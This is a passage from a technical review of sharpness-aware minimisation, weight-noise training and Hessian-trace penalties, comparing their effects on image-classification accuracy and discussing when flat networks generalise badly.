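| Bisla and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, basic augmentation | 79.4% | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.6% | 76.8% | 77.2% |
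| Jacobson and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 79.3% | 79.0% | 81.2% |

The gain of 8.3 points in the first row comes from networks trained without data augmentation, which overfit badly. With augmentation, the gains were much smaller. This suggests that the benefits of noise and augmentation partly overlap.

The last row shows the best result from several noise scales, and it is still slightly below SGD. The noise did make the networks flatter in the sense Jacobson and colleagues cared about. When they added strong noise to the trained weights ($\sigma=0.05$ on their scale), test accuracy was 56.2% after SGD, 66.5% after SAM and 71.0% after noise training. Under weaker noise ($\sigma=0.02$), SAM was best. Training for low average sharpness therefore made the networks more robust to large weight noise but did not improve their performance without noise.

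They also found that noisy training loss poorly predicts noisy test loss. On TinyImageNet, the network trained with the most noise had the worst noisy training loss of the group at every noise scale they measured, yet the best noisy test accuracy. The training was supposed to minimise noisy training loss, and by that measure this network was neither the best fit nor the flattest.

Li and colleagues blame noise training's weaker results on convergence. To raise the loss as much as SAM's step does, random noise has to move the weights about 100 times as far, and noise that large stops training from settling. Their remedy is to mix the gradients at the noisy and original weights. With a share $\lambda$ for the noisy loss, the objective becomes

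$$\lambda(L+S_\sigma)+(1-\lambda)L=L+\lambda S_\sigma .$$

On CIFAR-100, the mixed method raised ResNet18's accuracy from 80.2% to 81.2%, above SAM's 80.5%. A stronger trace penalty probably doesn't explain the gain, because the two methods' penalties are similar when the noise is small. They are proportional to $0.01^2=0.0001$ for the plain method, which used $\sigma=0.01$, and $0.5\times0.015^2\approx0.00011$ for the mixed method, which used $\sigma=0.015$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The gain more likely comes from the larger noise, the cleaner gradient, or the second batch of data the mixed method uses at each step.

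Another of their experiments raises doubts about whether flatness explains why SAM generalises better than SGD. When SAM computed its two gradients on different batches, its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 78.3%, almost the same as SGD's. If SAM worked by flattening the loss over the whole training set, the batches probably wouldn't have to match.

### What does weight noise penalise?

Dauphin and colleagues looked for the reason in the two parts of the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton part and the part due to the network's nonlinearity. They compared three methods often treated as equivalent: plain weight noise, a direct penalty on the Hessian trace, and a penalty on the Gauss-Newton trace alone.

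The Gauss-Newton penalty needs only gradients. For each training example, one draws a label at random from the network's own predicted probabilities and squares the length of the gradient for that label. With two classes, a margin $m$ and probability $p$ for the right class, the average is

$$\big[p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2\big]\,\|\nabla_w m\|^2=p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_w m\|^2,$$

which is the Gauss-Newton trace for that example.

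On ImageNet, the Gauss-Newton penalty raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.6 points, while weight noise and the full trace penalty gave little improvement. The order was the same on CIFAR-10. Dauphin and colleagues conclude that it is harmful to penalise the nonlinear part, because it contains information about what the network would gain if different units were active. (They leave out the factor of $\tfrac12$ in the expansion, so at a given $\sigma^2$ their weight noise is only half as strong as the direct trace penalty. They tested a range of strengths, so this probably doesn't affect the conclusion.)

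The two traces are equal at a perfect fit, so any difference in test accuracy between networks that fit almost perfectly must come from the path training takes, and measuring the trace of the finished network would not show it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the success of paired noise. For small $\sigma$, a plus-minus pair adds $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}z^\top Hz$ to the loss, where $z=\varepsilon/\sigma$. Dauphin and colleagues' full trace penalty has the same form and also uses one random draw, but it barely helped. Dauphin and colleagues trained from scratch, while Zhang and colleagues mostly fine-tuned on small datasets, where overfitting is a bigger problem. This difference may not fully explain the results, because paired noise also helped a little when Zhang and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on 3.3 million captioned images. The model's score for finding the right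 image from a caption was 37.5% with paired noise and 36.1% with SGD.

### Flattest networks that generalise badly

In some problems, the flattest solution is provably a good one. Zhang and colleagues study how to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from random measurements. Among all solutions that fit the measurements, the true matrix has nearly the lowest Hessian trace. In a simulation with a $100\times100$ matrix of rank 5, ordinary gradient descent fitted the measurements but overfitted. Training with either kind of noise found solutions that generalised, and paired noise gave the best results.

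Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, show that whether reducing sharpness improves generalisation depends on the data and the architecture. Even among two-layer ReLU networks, they identify three cases. In one, flatness provably implies generalisation. In the other two, some of the flattest networks generalise badly. Algorithms that minimise sharpness also fail in one of these cases, but in the other they still find networks that generalise well.

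A small diagonal linear network shows how flatness can fail to settle the matter. Let the output be $u_1v_1x_1+u_2v_2x_2$, with one training example that has inputs $(1,1)$ and target 1. The network fits whenever the coefficients $\beta_1=u_1v_1$ and $\beta_2=u_2v_2$ add up to 1. Under squared loss, the trace is then

$$2(u_1^2+v_1^2+u_2^2+v_2^2)\;\ge\;4(|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|)\;\ge\;4 .$$

Networks with coefficients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ can both reach the minimum Hessian trace of 4, and when they do, their average sharpness is equal at every noise scale. If the true target is always $x_1$, the first network makes no errors, but on a test example with inputs $(1,-1)$ the second outputs $-1$ instead of $1$. Both are as flat as possible, so whether training finds the first network depends on something else, such as the initial weights.

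Wen and colleagues' third case is the hardest to reconcile with the usual argument that low sharpness explains good generalisation because algorithms that minimise sharpness generalise well. In this case, such an algorithm does find a network that generalises well, but other networks are just as flat and generalise badly, so low sharpness cannot be the full explanation.

### A good regulariser can be a poor predictor

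A penalty has to improve a network compared with the same network trained without it. A predictor has to rank networks that may differ in many other ways. Suppose that a trace penalty works on two architectures:

| Network | Trace | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| A, no penalty | 100 | 0.30 |
| A, with penalty | 50 | 0.25 |
| B, no penalty | 400 | 0.15 |
| B, with penalty | 200 | 0.10 |

The penalty halves the trace and shrinks the generalisation gap for both A and B. But both versions of B have a higher trace and a smaller gap than either version of A, so ranking by trace gets four of the six pairs wrong, and Kendall's τ is −0.33.

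Zhang and colleagues tested standard SAM, an unnormalised version that takes a longer step where the gradient is larger, and an adaptive version that scales the step to the size of each weight. Pairing the three methods on each of the six datasets gives 18 comparisons between networks with the same architecture. In 14 of them, the network with the lower trace had the lower test accuracy. Most of the differences in accuracy are only a few tenths of a point, so this is weak evidence that a lower trace goes with lower accuracy, but it gives no support for choosing between these methods by their trace.

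Lowering the trace further can also stop improving generalisation. On one image dataset, Zhang and colleagues increased SAM's distance $\rho$ from 0.001 to 0.02, which lowered the trace from 4,920 to 3,159 and raised accuracy from 73.6% to 76.6%. At $\rho=0.05$ the trace fell slightly more, to 3,028, but accuracy dropped to 73.8%, so comparing only the first two settings would have overstated how well the trace predicts accuracy.
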